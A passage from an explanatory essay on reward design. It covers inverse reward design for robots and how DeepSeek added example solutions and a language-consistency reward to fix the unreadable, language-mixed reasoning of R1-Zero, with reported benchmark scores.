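A designer who doesn't care about wear would leave it out half the time. Starting from even odds, the robot would conclude, at about 8 to 1, that wear doesn't matter. But the designer may never have thought about it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that their model doesn't account for systematic mistakes like this one. They expect robots will need to ask designers follow-up questions, much as Merker and colleagues' robots ask about neglected features.

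### A similar problem in a language model

Rewards for results can also leave a language model's reasoning unconstrained. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning. It was rewarded only for correct answers and for following a required format. The model became good at mathematics, but its reasoning was hard to read and often mixed languages.

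DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero's successor, DeepSeek-R1, on thousands of readable example solutions. It then added a reward for the share of words in the target language. On a 2024 mathematics competition, R1-Zero scored 77.9%. The new model scored 59.0% after the examples and 74.0% after reinforcement learning with the language reward. These stages differed in other ways too, so the scores do not isolate the effect of readability on performance. In a separate test on a smaller model, the reward kept the language of the reasoning consistent, with similar results in mathematics and slightly worse ones in coding.

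Mixing languages may sometimes help a model reason. Li and colleagues found in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025) that forcing a model to use one language lowered its accuracy on mathematics problems by 5.6 percentage points. Similarly, an odd grip could be useful if it suits the robot's build.

This case is like that of the hands in that examples and an extra reward supplied a preference missing from the reward for results. But a program can count words in the wrong language, and nobody has a comparable formula for plausible finger motion. A video of a hand also shows how the fingers moved, while readable reasoning may not show how a model reached its answer.
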